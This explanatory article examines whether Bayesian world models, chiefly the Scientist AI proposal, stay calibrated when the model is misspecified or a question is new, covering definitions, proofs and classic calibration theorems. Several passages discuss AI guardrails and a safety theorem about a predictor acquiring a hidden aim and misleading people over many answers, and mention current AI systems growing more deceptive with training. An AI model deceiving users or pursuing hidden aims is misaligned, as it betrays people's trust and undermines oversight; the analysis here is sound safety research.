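# Whether Bayesian world models stay calibrated when the model is wrong or the question is new

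## What does it mean for a Bayesian predictor to be calibrated?

A Bayesian predictor answers questions with probabilities, which it derives by weighing rival hypotheses against data. It is calibrated if those probabilities match frequencies, so that about 90% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 90% are true. Calibration matters for AI safety because some researchers want to build very capable AI as a predictor of this kind, with no goals of its own. They argue partly that its probabilities would stay away from 0 and 1 wherever the evidence is thin, so nobody would mistake a guess for knowledge. Calibration could fail if the true explanation is missing from the hypotheses, if the neural network computing the probabilities only approximates the correct ones, or if a question lies far from anything in the data.

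### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a laboratory has a new catalyst and two theories of how it works. The catalyst should succeed in 80% of trials if theory A is right and in 40% if theory B is right. Before any trial, the chemists find the theories equally plausible and give each a probability of 50%. This starting probability is the prior. They run two trials, and both succeed. The probability of the data under a theory is the likelihood of that theory, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for B. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each theory is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The products are 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 for A and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for B, so A now has a probability of 80% and B has 20%. These updated probabilities are the posterior.

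The chemists forecast the next trial by averaging the two theories' predictions, each weighted by that theory's posterior probability: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. At 72%, it is lower than the 80% the chemists would have forecast using only the leading theory.

Several explanations often fit the training data equally well. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), ordinary neural networks are prone to forgetting some of them, because the usual training objectives do not penalise a network for putting all its weight on one. If two equally good explanations disagree about whether an action is harmful, such a network may settle arbitrarily on the one in which the action is harmless, whereas a Bayesian average keeps both in the forecast.

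The 72% also depends on what the chemists assumed at the start. If they had given theory A a prior of only 20%, the same two successes would have left each theory at 50% and the forecast at 60%. No number of trials would have added the right theory to their list if they had left it out.

The forecast combines two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the chemists were sure of theory A, they would still expect one trial in five to fail. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance in the world. They are also unsure which theory is right, which is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. A single probability doesn't separate the two, so a forecaster might give 50% for a fair coin or for a subject they know nothing about. Anyone deciding whether to pay for another experiment needs to know how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, because further trials reduce only that part.

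### Calibration, coverage and log-loss

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain calibration with a medical classifier that estimates the chance of retinal disease from an eye scan. If the classifier is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease come from diseased eyes, as do half of those it gives a 50% chance. A doctor can use these probabilities to decide on follow-up, which should be different for a 0.1% chance of disease than for a 30% chance, although both patients are probably healthy.

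A classifier is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies. If it gives each scan in a group an 80% chance of showing disease, it is overconfident if only 60% of them do and underconfident if all of them do. Low probabilities can also be overconfident. A system that gives a 1% chance to events that happen 10% of the time is overconfident that they will not happen. When the events are accidents, this is more dangerous than being overconfident that they will happen.

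For quantities such as temperature, the matching idea is coverage, which is how often the true value falls within intervals that are supposed to contain it with a given probability. Rudner and Toner's example is a forecast that the day's maximum temperature has a 95% chance of falling between 82 and 88 °F. If only 70 out of 100 such ranges contain the actual maximum, rather than 95, the forecaster is overconfident. A forecast's usefulness also depends on the width of the range. A range of 83 to 85 °F with the same coverage would be more useful, while a range of −100 to 200 °F would contain the maximum on every day of the year but wouldn't help anyone make plans.

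Calibrated probabilities for single events can be uninformative in the same way. Suppose that 30% of the patients at an eye clinic have a disease. A classifier that gives every scan a 30% probability of disease is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the doctor distinguish between patients. A classifier that gives 90% to a quarter of the scans and 10% to the rest is also calibrated if the disease turns up at those rates, and the doctor can use it to decide whom to treat.

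The two classifiers differ in their log-loss, the standard penalty for probabilistic forecasts. A forecast's log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, 4.6 if it was 1%, and infinite if it was 0%. Over many patients, the classifier that always gives 30% averages 0.61, and the more discriminating one averages 0.33.

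Miscalibration also increases log-loss. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 70% has an average log-loss of 0.61, and one who always says 90% has an average of 0.76. No constant forecast has a lower average than the true frequency. The difference of 0.15 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the truth and the forecast, which is the average extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true.

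Developers commonly train neural classifiers to minimise log-loss, also called cross-entropy. Rudner and Toner point out that this penalty discourages confident errors on the training data to some extent, but does not necessarily produce well-calibrated predictions.

A predictor can also be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated on some kinds of question. Suppose a system gives 90% to each of 1,000 statements about chemistry, and 900 of them are true. A test on the whole set would show perfect calibration. But suppose 950 of the statements concern textbook reactions and 50 concern compounds that nobody has made before. If 890 of the textbook statements are true and only 10 of the others, the system is slightly underconfident about textbook reactions (94% true) and very overconfident about new compounds (20% true).

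Calibration is therefore always relative to a query distribution, meaning how likely each question is to be asked when the system is in use. If chemists asked this system equal numbers of textbook questions and questions about new compounds, about 57% of its "90%" statements would be true, even though the system itself had not changed. Rudner and Toner point out more generally that a model that seems well calibrated is not guaranteed to be calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data. Scientific research routinely raises questions that differ in this way.

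### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, is the best-developed proposal for an AI without goals. The version that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that might explain the data and weights them by their posterior probability, using a prior that favours shorter theories. An inference machine takes a question with its context and returns the probability of an answer, averaged over the theories. Computing the exact average would take far too long, so a neural network learns to approximate the result for any query, which is called amortized inference. The design aims to avoid giving the system goals by fitting the network to a fixed body of data and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers on the world. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson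 and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as resting on affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, and seeks to limit the first two while pursuing intelligence. The system is intended to help human scientists, support research on building more capable AI safely, and serve as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

A system without goals can still do harm, because people and machines act on its answers. Suppose an AI agent proposes to release an engineered microbe that digests plastic waste, and a guardrail blocks any action that the predictor gives more than a 1% chance of causing serious damage. The predictor puts the chance at 0.1% when it is really 20%, so the guardrail allows the release. This can happen without any deceit or hidden aim in the predictor. A chemist who asks whether a new reaction is safe to run at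 industrial scale, and reads "99%", could be misled in the same way. A long record of good answers increases the danger, because it gives people less reason to check.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that wrong but highly confident predictions could be catastrophic where the stakes are high, and gave this as a reason for the Bayesian approach. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more formal account, calls a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and adds that an honest predictor can be mistaken. Its safety theorem concerns harm that would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. It does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

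### Two gaps between the answer and the truth

To see where such mistakes come from, it helps to keep apart three sets of probabilities, which Bengio and colleagues define in the 2026 paper:

- P*, the true distribution, is the unknown set of probabilities that actually govern the world and the data.
- P_n, the ideal posterior, is the set of exact Bayesian beliefs that follow from a chosen prior and n pieces of data.
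- Q, the trained predictor, is the neural network, with any added sampling, that approximates the ideal posterior.

Users only ever see answers from Q. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for a model of any size, and nobody knows P*.

For a query about an answer y in a context x, each of the three supplies a probability, written P*(y | x), P_n(y | x) and Q(y | x). The distance between the system's answer and the truth then obeys a simple rule of arithmetic, the triangle inequality:

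|Q(y | x) − P*(y | x)| ≤ |Q(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| + |P_n(y | x) − P*(y | x)|

In words, the error of Q is at most the gap between Q and P_n plus the gap between P_n and P*.

In the catalyst example, suppose that humidity, which neither theory mentions, also affects the catalyst, that its real success rate in this laboratory is 35%, and that the two early successes were luck. Then P* for the next trial is 0.35, while P_n is 0.72, as calculated above. If a network trained to approximate P_n returns 0.90, it is 0.18 above the ideal posterior, which is itself 0.37 above the truth, so the total error is 0.55. If the network returned 0.60 instead, its error of 0.12 would be in the opposite direction and would cancel part of the posterior's error, leaving a total of 0.25. The rule gives an upper limit because the two errors can partly cancel in this way, but that is luck and can't be relied on.

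The two gaps have different remedies. A larger network and longer training can lower Q from 0.90 to 0.72 but no further, which is still more than twice the true rate of 35%. Bengio and colleagues call the uncertainty that more computing would remove "computational uncertainty", to distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. More trials would close part of the remaining gap. The posterior would eventually settle on theory B and the forecast on 40%, but the last five percentage points would remain until somebody thought of a theory that included humidity. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis in the model matches the true distribution. Bengio and colleagues list it, along with too little data and a bad prior, among the reasons P_n itself can be mistaken.

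Rudner and Toner write that Bayesian inference is guaranteed to represent a model's predictive uncertainty accurately, but that the guarantee disappears once researchers have to approximate, as they must with neural networks. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the model's uncertainty, P_n, not P*.

A large gap is not always dangerous. If the laws of nature settle a question, such as whether a certain compound explodes at 200 °C, then P* is 0 or 1 and all the doubt in P_n is epistemic. An answer of 50% is then off by 50 percentage points, but it does little damage because anyone who reads it knows that a test is needed. An answer of 2% for a compound that does explode is more dangerous because it could lead someone to skip that test. A predictor can also be calibrated despite large gaps. The classifier that gave 30% to every scan was calibrated, even though its answer was far from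 the truth for each patient. For safety, gaps matter most when the answer is close to 0 or 1 and people will rely on it. The rest of the text examines the two gaps with a focus on those answers.

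## What is claimed for Scientist AI, and on what assumptions?

Between February 2025 and July 2026, the claim that Scientist AI would avoid confident errors became more precise and narrower. It began as an informal argument and was later given a definition and a proof. The claim now concerns how often the trained predictor Q is confident where the ideal posterior P_n is not. The proof does not cover how often P_n is itself confident and wrong.

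### The claim in words

Bengio and colleagues made the original case in 2025 without equations. They expected the system to guard against overconfidence by averaging over competing theories and learning how far to trust its own outputs. They saw evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception as their training grows, but said a Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, P_n, which the network should approach more closely. As in the catalyst example, more computing power would not correct an error in P_n itself.

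In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the research programme, Bengio made the claim more specific by treating the predictor as a classifier with three answers. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it has learned rather than what a person would say.) A probability close enough to 1 means "true", one close enough to 0 means "false", and anything in between means "unknown". He argued that people can come to trust "true" and "false" as data and computing power grow, but can't read much into "unknown", because the system might fail to report something it could have worked out. He thought this was enough for safety, since people can decline to act when the answer is "unknown".

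The argument applies to statements that follow from the data, such as theorems, but the answers to most questions about harm do not. Nobody can deduce today, for example, whether an accident will happen next year. Bengio proposed asking about the probability instead. "The posterior probability of an accident is between 0.90 and 0.95" is a statement about the result of a calculation, so it is either true or false, and enough computing would determine which. He said "we can feel safe" if the system is confident that the probability of harm is below a chosen threshold.

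That last step draws a conclusion about the world from a fact about P_n. In the engineered microbe example, the predictor assigned a 0.1% chance of serious damage when the real chance was 20%. If P_n also assigns 0.1%, then the statement "the posterior probability of damage is below 1%" is true and high confidence in it is justified, but the microbe still has a 20% chance of causing serious damage.

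In April 2026 Bengio discussed the proposal on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a system that had learned from verified facts in mathematics and the hard sciences would also work in a field such as psychology. Bengio replied that if it failed, it would lack confidence. With too little data or training, he said, it would give a probability far from 0 and 1. It would also attach a confidence interval to each probability, so that it could reject questions it couldn't answer reliably.

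This is reasonable to expect of P_n when the right theory is among its hypotheses, because data that cannot separate rival theories leave several of them with substantial weight. It is less obvious for a neural network, which returns a number even for questions its training did not prepare it to answer. Bengio accepted in the same interview that neural networks will always make mistakes. He also said that the mathematical guarantees did not depend on the confidence intervals, which would only improve the odds.

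### What the system would learn from

Much of what people write is false, so a posterior conditioned on every sentence in its training data as fact would be useless. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore begin by sorting the data into two kinds of record, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

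In one example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record that the society made this claim is true, even though the claim is false. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a latent variable, meaning a statement that the system has not observed but must give a probability. During training, the system has to consider the truth of each claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. It treats claims in scientific papers the same way, so it can doubt a consensus that fits the measurements badly.

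Users would then ask questions in the form reserved for facts and receive the system's estimate of what is true, not of what people would say. This depends on the factual form keeping its meaning in fields where the data contain few verified facts. If "this compound is stable" gradually came to mean "chemists would call this compound stable", the system could give a confident, correct answer about what chemists would say when the user had asked whether the compound is stable. In his talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out this kind of drift, although he had arguments against it. The 2026 paper assumes that it will not happen, given enough data and computing power, and recommends testing that assumption in any real system.

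### Epistemic caution

The central definition in the 2026 paper, Definition 4.2, describes a particular kind of overconfidence. It uses a number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 to set how confident an answer must be before it counts. A query is a failure at level ρ if either of these holds:

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ

When ρ = 0.1, a query is a failure if Q is above 0.95 while P_n is below 0.90, or if Q is below 0.05 while P_n is above 0.10.

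| Q | P_n | Failure at ρ = 0.1? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes | Q is above 0.95 and P_n is below 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | Yes | Q is below 0.05 and P_n is above 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No | P_n is also above 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | No | Q is not confident |
| 0.94 | 0.30 | No | Q is just short of 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | No, even if the statement is false | Q agrees with P_n |

Bengio and colleagues require caution at every level of ρ, which closes the apparent loophole in the case with Q at 0.94 and P_n at 0.30. At ρ = 0.2, for instance, the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.80, so the case counts as a failure. The bottom row of the table is a more serious problem because a user reads "97%" for a false statement and the definition does not count this as a failure at any level of ρ. It is not counted because P_n also gives the statement a high probability.

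Rare harms call for a small ρ. Suppose a guardrail should block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing serious damage. If Q gives 0.1% and P_n gives 9%, that does not count as a failure at ρ = 0.1, even though P_n is nine times the limit. At ρ = 0.01, a failure is a query on which Q is below 0.5% while P_n is above 1%, which is the error the guardrail needs to avoid.

A predictor will always fail on some queries, so the property Bengio and colleagues want concerns how often it fails. They call a predictor epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures on the queries it receives in actual use falls towards zero as training continues.

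### The proof

The two-sentence proof that Scientist AI has this property rests on Assumption 4.13, which concerns the gap between Q and P_n on the questions people will ask. Under this assumption, the gap exceeds a margin δ on only a share of those questions, and both δ and that share shrink to zero as training continues.

Proposition 4.14 follows from this. With ρ = 0.1, any failure has Q and P_n on opposite sides of the interval from 0.90 to 0.95, or of the interval from 0.05 to 0.10, so they differ by more than 0.05. After enough training, δ is below 0.05, so every failure is a question on which the gap exceeds δ. The share of such questions goes to zero by assumption, so the share of failures does too. For example, if the gap were above 0.03 on only 0.2% of questions, at most 0.2% of questions could be failures at ρ = 0.1.

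The reasoning is valid, but it assumes the part that is hard to show, which is that Q gets close to P_n on almost every question. Given that assumption, it follows almost immediately that Q can't often be confident where P_n is not.

Bengio and colleagues give a partial argument for this assumption. They require a training objective whose only minimum is P_n, and any sequence of predictors that approaches that minimum must converge to P_n on every query. If training reached the minimum, the assumption would hold. They do not prove that training a neural network would reach it, or estimate how much computing that would take.

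Until training reaches that point, large errors can remain on questions that carry little weight in the training objective. Suppose questions about new compounds make up 0.1% of the training queries, and Q is off by 0.5 on all of them. This adds only 0.0005 to the average gap, so it would be easy to miss. But a chemistry laboratory might ask such questions a fifth of the time.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in Remark 4.15. They write that their guarantee concerns the distribution of queries as a whole, and that after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which Q is overconfident. But rare queries can be the important ones. Suppose a system answers a million questions, 500 of them about compounds that nobody has made, and fails on one question in 10,000 overall. All 100 failures could be among those 500, which would be a 20% failure rate for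 new compounds.

Bengio and colleagues compare such overconfidence to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments test it in new conditions. They expect these cases to become rarer as training progresses. Their comparison fits an error in P_n at least as well. Physicists who trusted Newton's mechanics near the speed of light had calculated correctly, but their evidence came from much slower objects. An exact Bayesian with the same evidence might have been just as confident. In that case, further training would only make Q reproduce the error.

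Claim 4.18 extends the argument to decisions that depend on a threshold, such as those of a guardrail. The guardrail uses Q in place of P_n and leaves a margin for the difference between them. Suppose Q is within 0.4 percentage points of P_n on almost all questions, and the limit on the chance of harm is 1%. The guardrail should then allow an action only if Q is below 0.6%, which keeps P_n below 1% except on the few questions with a larger gap. If the gap could be as large as 2 percentage points, no value of Q would be low enough, and the guardrail would have to block everything. Using the claim therefore requires knowing how large the gap is, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

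### From the ideal posterior to the truth

Nothing in the definition or the proof ties P_n to the truth. For that, the 2026 paper relies on further requirements, of which three matter most here:

- **Realizability.** At least one causal model in the system's model class must match the true distribution P* exactly. Bengio and colleagues defend this by pointing to the generality of a language that includes words, mathematics and computer code.
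- **Informative data.** As the data grow without limit, they must reveal as much about which causal model is correct as all observable facts together could.
- **Shared mechanisms.** Every future event must follow the same causal mechanism as some past event, as it would if the laws of nature never change.

These requirements concern the world and the long run, so a developer can't check them by looking at a particular dataset. For instance, the requirement of informative data concerns what happens as the amount of data grows without bound. A data stream could meet it even if the first trillion records contained nothing about the kind of compound a chemist is asking about.

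Even when all the requirements hold, the conclusion about accuracy is limited. Under Proposition 4.16, Q can be made to approach the behaviour of the posterior with unlimited data, but only for statements that follow from what the system has observed. Bengio and colleagues point out that most statements do not. For those statements, including nearly every forecast of harm, the guarantee is that Q can indicate which range P_n falls in.

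The proof supports the claim that confident predictions that disagree with P_n become rare. If P_n is itself calibrated, this is the same as the paper's headline claim that "confident-but-miscalibrated predictions become vanishingly rare". Otherwise, the two claims differ.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for P_n to identify the relevant hazards. They also omit corrections for finite data and computing, so the accuracy results apply only in the limit. They answer the objection that every real system has finite amounts of both by saying that it should use wide margins and withhold answers when its uncertainty is large. This would help when the system detects its uncertainty, but when P_n is confidently wrong, the uncertainty looks small and the system would not withhold its answer.

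### Why the safety theorem does not cover honest mistakes

The same paper also contains a safety theorem about a different danger, that a predictor acquires a hidden aim and misleads people over many answers. To bound the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with a similar training loss. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If no band had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplied the share by no more than 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

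The theorem is only reassuring if dangerous predictors are extremely rare to begin with. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users, or 10,000 messages in all, to harm those users severely. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation to illustrate the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

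The same calculation gives a very different result for a harm that needs only one error, because 1% of predictors make that error. For example, a single wrong answer could convince a chemist that a dangerous reaction is safe at industrial scale. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described the theorem as protection against anything that a neural network with random settings could achieve only by incredible luck, but such a network could easily give one wrong answer.

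The theorem's measure of danger also has a problem, because it uses probabilities from P_n, not from P*. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with giving no answers at all. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

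Suppose the damage from the plastic-eating microbe has a 0.1% chance of happening anyway, and the predictor's answer leads to a release that raises the true chance to 20%. The true log-odds rise by about 5.5. If P_n puts the chance at 0.1% with or without the release, the measured increase is zero, and the predictor counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues also assume that deployment guided by P_n would keep the risk within the agreed limit, but they measure that risk with P_n too. A hazard that P_n does not detect would therefore pass both checks.

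LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. It also describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the case does not cover. For the kind of safety in the theorem, accuracy means closeness to P_n. Whether being closer to P_n also prevents confident mistakes in science depends on how good P_n is.

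### What LawZero has built and tested

Neither LawZero's announcement, dated 2 July 2026, nor the current text of the paper, dated 14 July, reports a working Scientist AI or an experiment on epistemic caution. The paper sets out requirements for the contextualization step but no finished algorithm for it. Its authors say they have not verified that current training methods would preserve the abilities of ordinary language models. Their list of future work includes finding an efficient way to approximate the posterior with calibrated uncertainty and testing whether epistemic caution holds in practice.

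In April, Bengio described two experiments that LawZero planned to run. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, using the new objective and the contextualized data, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same source material. The other would continue training a larger existing model with the new method. This would be cheaper and produce a more capable system, but it would give up the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by then, while Bengio thought a full-scale model built from scratch would cost billions.

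The first versions may therefore fall outside the theory. Bengio agreed with 80,000 Hours that an early "scrappy system" was part of the plan, and said the mathematics probably would not apply to it. He thought it would probably still be fine as an additional guardrail for existing AI agents, but gave no test results to support this.

The planned experiments are also mainly about deception. Bengio wanted to show that the new training makes models more honest without making them less capable. Capability had proved hard to compare, because a little extra training on almost anything lowered the benchmark scores of most of the open models LawZero had tried. Bengio suspected that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A successful result would be good evidence against hidden aims, but a system that doesn't deceive people can still be overconfident about a new compound.

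Epistemic caution is harder to test because its definition compares Q with P_n, which nobody can calculate for a system of this size. Researchers could use small artificial problems with known exact posteriors, although success there might not carry over to large models. The 2026 paper proposes checking whether a system answers consistently when someone rewords a question, translates it or asks about its logical consequences. These checks would expose some errors, but a system can be consistent and wrong. A more direct test of what users need would be to record the system's probabilities for open scientific questions and compare them with the results of later experiments. This would measure Q against the truth, so it would catch errors in P_n as well as in the approximation.

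## When is an exact posterior guaranteed to be calibrated?

Suppose the trained predictor Q matched the ideal posterior P_n exactly. Its answers would be calibrated on average if the true world were drawn at random from the system's own prior. For one fixed world, the known guarantees require the prior to give the truth some weight, and they cover only the long run or a total over many predictions, so the system could still be confidently wrong on particular new questions.

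### Worlds picked from the prior

In the catalyst example, the chemists gave theories A and B a prior probability of 50% each, and two successful trials raised A to 80%. If 10,000 laboratories ran the same two trials, with A true in half of them and B in the other half, both trials would succeed in 64% of the A laboratories (3,200) and 16% of the B laboratories (800). Theory A would therefore be true in 3,200 of the 4,000 laboratories that saw two successes, or 80%, which matches the posterior.

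The general proof is just as short. For any statement y, take all the datasets D after which the posterior probability of y is 90%. Writing P_0 for the prior, the probability that one of these datasets turns up and y is true is

Σ P_0(D) × P_0(y | D) = 0.9 × Σ P_0(D)

Dividing by Σ P_0(D), the probability that one of these datasets occurs, gives 0.9. The argument works for any amount of data and any statement, including one about a compound that nobody has made. It also works for intervals. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, written for users of the statistical software Stan, explains that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time when the true value comes from the prior.

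The guarantee fails if the worlds are not drawn from the prior. Suppose theory A is true in only 2,000 of the 10,000 laboratories. Then 1,280 laboratories where A is true and 1,280 where B is true see two successes, so A is true in half of them, but the chemists still give it 80%. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) stress in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that the guarantee holds only if the same prior generates the truth and enters the calculation. They add that psychologists often choose priors for convenience and rarely have a reliable way to check them. A system that reasons about the whole world faces a harder version of this problem, because there is only one world and nobody knows what process, if any, selected it.

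### Expecting to be calibrated

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), studied a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns whether it rained, and updates by Bayes' rule. A critic checks the forecasts on selected days, such as all those with a forecast near 30%, and may use any selection rule as long as the choice of a day does not depend on that day's weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the critic never stops picking days, the share of rainy days among them will approach the average forecast for those days.

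The proof uses the forecaster's own probabilities. Each day's error is the outcome, 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast. Given everything the forecaster knew the day before, the expected error is zero. Errors of this kind don't tend to build up in one direction, so their average shrinks to zero as the number of days grows.

A forecaster can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be wrong. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. Those beliefs are consistent, so the theorem applies to them, but ordinary weather would contradict them within days. Oakes (1985) showed that every forecaster the theorem covers can fail. For any forecasting method, the weather could follow a rule under which it rains on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast and 80% of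 the days with a 30% forecast.

Dawid found the result troubling because a consistent forecaster gives long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, and so can never treat a bad record as a reason to adjust the forecasts. He thought the problem was harmless for a statistical system that people build, because they use it tentatively and change it when its predictions conflict with reality. It would also be harmless for Scientist AI if its developers kept checking its answers against outcomes. Asking the system about its own calibration could not replace those checks, because an exact posterior would give its long-run calibration a probability of one even if its prior were very bad.

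Dawid also gave conditions under which the forecaster is calibrated. The true distribution must belong to a model with a finite number of adjustable parameters, the prior must cover all their possible values, and the data must eventually be enough to identify the correct ones. The forecasts then approach the true probabilities. If a catalyst has an unknown but constant success rate, and the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the forecast after r successes in n trials is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 70 successes in 100 trials, it is 71/102, or about 70%.

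A simple calibration check can miss that these conditions have failed. Suppose the catalyst works 80% of the time after a success but 20% of the time after a failure. It succeeds in half of all trials, and the forecasts settle at 50%, so they look calibrated overall. But the forecasts are also about 50% for trials that follow a success, and 80% of those trials succeed.

### Merging with the truth

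A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers models of any size. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* presents it as a result about two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data. The true distribution P* can replace one of the priors. The theorem's one condition is absolute continuity, meaning that any event with a prior probability of zero must also have a true probability of zero. The forecaster's probabilities for the whole future then merge with the true ones, which means that the largest difference between the two over any future event shrinks to zero with probability 1 under P*.

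A prior that gives P* positive weight w always meets the condition, because an event with true probability p then has a prior probability of at least w × p. A prior that spreads its weight over a continuum may fail it. QuantEcon's example is a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A smooth prior over all possible biases assigns probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 65%, even though that event is certain, so the theorem does not apply. In the worst such cases, the largest difference stays at its maximum of 1 forever.

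Predictions of the near future are easier to get right. QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of the coin for two forecasters, one initially expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. By the end, their forecasts for the next toss differed by about one percentage point, but they still disagreed by 23 percentage points about some events in the infinite future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives weaker conditions under which forecasts of near events converge.

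The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, so an exact posterior could be badly wrong for any finite time. It also concerns only future data. Two theories can give the same probability to everything anyone will ever observe and still disagree about an experiment that nobody runs. Bengio's earlier essay on the proposal, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, points out that even infinite observational data can fit several causal models if the data do not cover all possible interventions. The posterior odds between those models then equal the prior odds. Whether an untried reaction would explode may depend on which of those models is right.

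### A limit on total error

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s, puts a number on how much error is possible. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that assign probabilities to data, and a program K bits long has a prior weight of about 2^−K. If one of these programs is the true theory, the forecaster's total log-loss can exceed the true theory's by at most K bits. (A bit is the log-loss for giving 50% to something that happens. It equals 0.69 on the scale of natural logarithms.)

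Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the true theory's weight by the probability that theory gave the observation, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. The logarithm of this factor is the forecaster's excess log-loss on that observation, so the total excess is the logarithm of the true theory's overall growth in weight. A weight that starts at 2^−K can grow by a factor of at most 2^K before it reaches 1, so the total excess can't be more than K bits.

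*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related bound for a deterministic world. The probabilities the forecaster gives to wrong outcomes sum to at most 0.693 × K over all time, or 693 for a 1,000-bit theory.

This guarantee is strong because the limit stays the same however many predictions the system makes. But it allows either many mild errors or a few extreme ones. The table shows how many errors of each size fit within 1,000 bits if the true theory was certain of the outcome each time.

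| Probability given to a true statement | Cost in bits | Errors that fit in 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 301 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 100 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 50 |

An exact posterior could therefore make 50 errors in which it gives odds of a million to one against the truth. Each error multiplies the weight of the true theory by a million, so after the fiftieth the theory would hold about 9% of the weight, which is too much for another error of that size. This limit doesn't prevent a disaster if the third error releases the engineered microbe. The figure of 1,000 bits is also a favorable assumption, since it amounts to only about 125 characters of ordinary text. A theory of a million bits would allow some 50,000 such errors.

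The bound does not restrict when the errors happen. Suppose a short but wrong theory predicts the behaviour of familiar compounds almost as well as the true one, so that the system loses only 100 bits over a century of chemical records. The bound then still allows a loss of up to 900 bits, enough for 45 errors at a million to one, when chemists turn to new compounds. A long run of success on familiar compounds would not rule out any of these errors.

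*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the loss that remains after a given history. The bounds need terms beyond the length of the true theory given the data so far, because a run of unlucky data can push the true theory's weight below its starting value. The loss after that point can exceed K bits. For most histories, the future loss is small.

Questions whose answers are never observed are a bigger gap for safety, because the total includes only predictions that the data later settle. If a chemist asks about a thousand compounds and nobody makes them, the predictor's answers add nothing to the total, however wrong they are. Similarly, when a guardrail blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so a predictor can be wrong about such actions indefinitely without using up any of its 1,000 bits.

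### False confidence when the truth is fixed

Liu and colleagues also discuss the false confidence theorem, which concerns a single world with a fixed truth. It comes from *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), by Balch, Martin and Ferson. Suppose a quantity has one true value and a forecaster spreads some probability over other values. Then for any level of confidence, such as 99%, there is a false statement about the quantity that will receive at least that much posterior probability in almost every repetition of the experiment. In the proof, this statement is that the quantity lies outside a small region around its true value.

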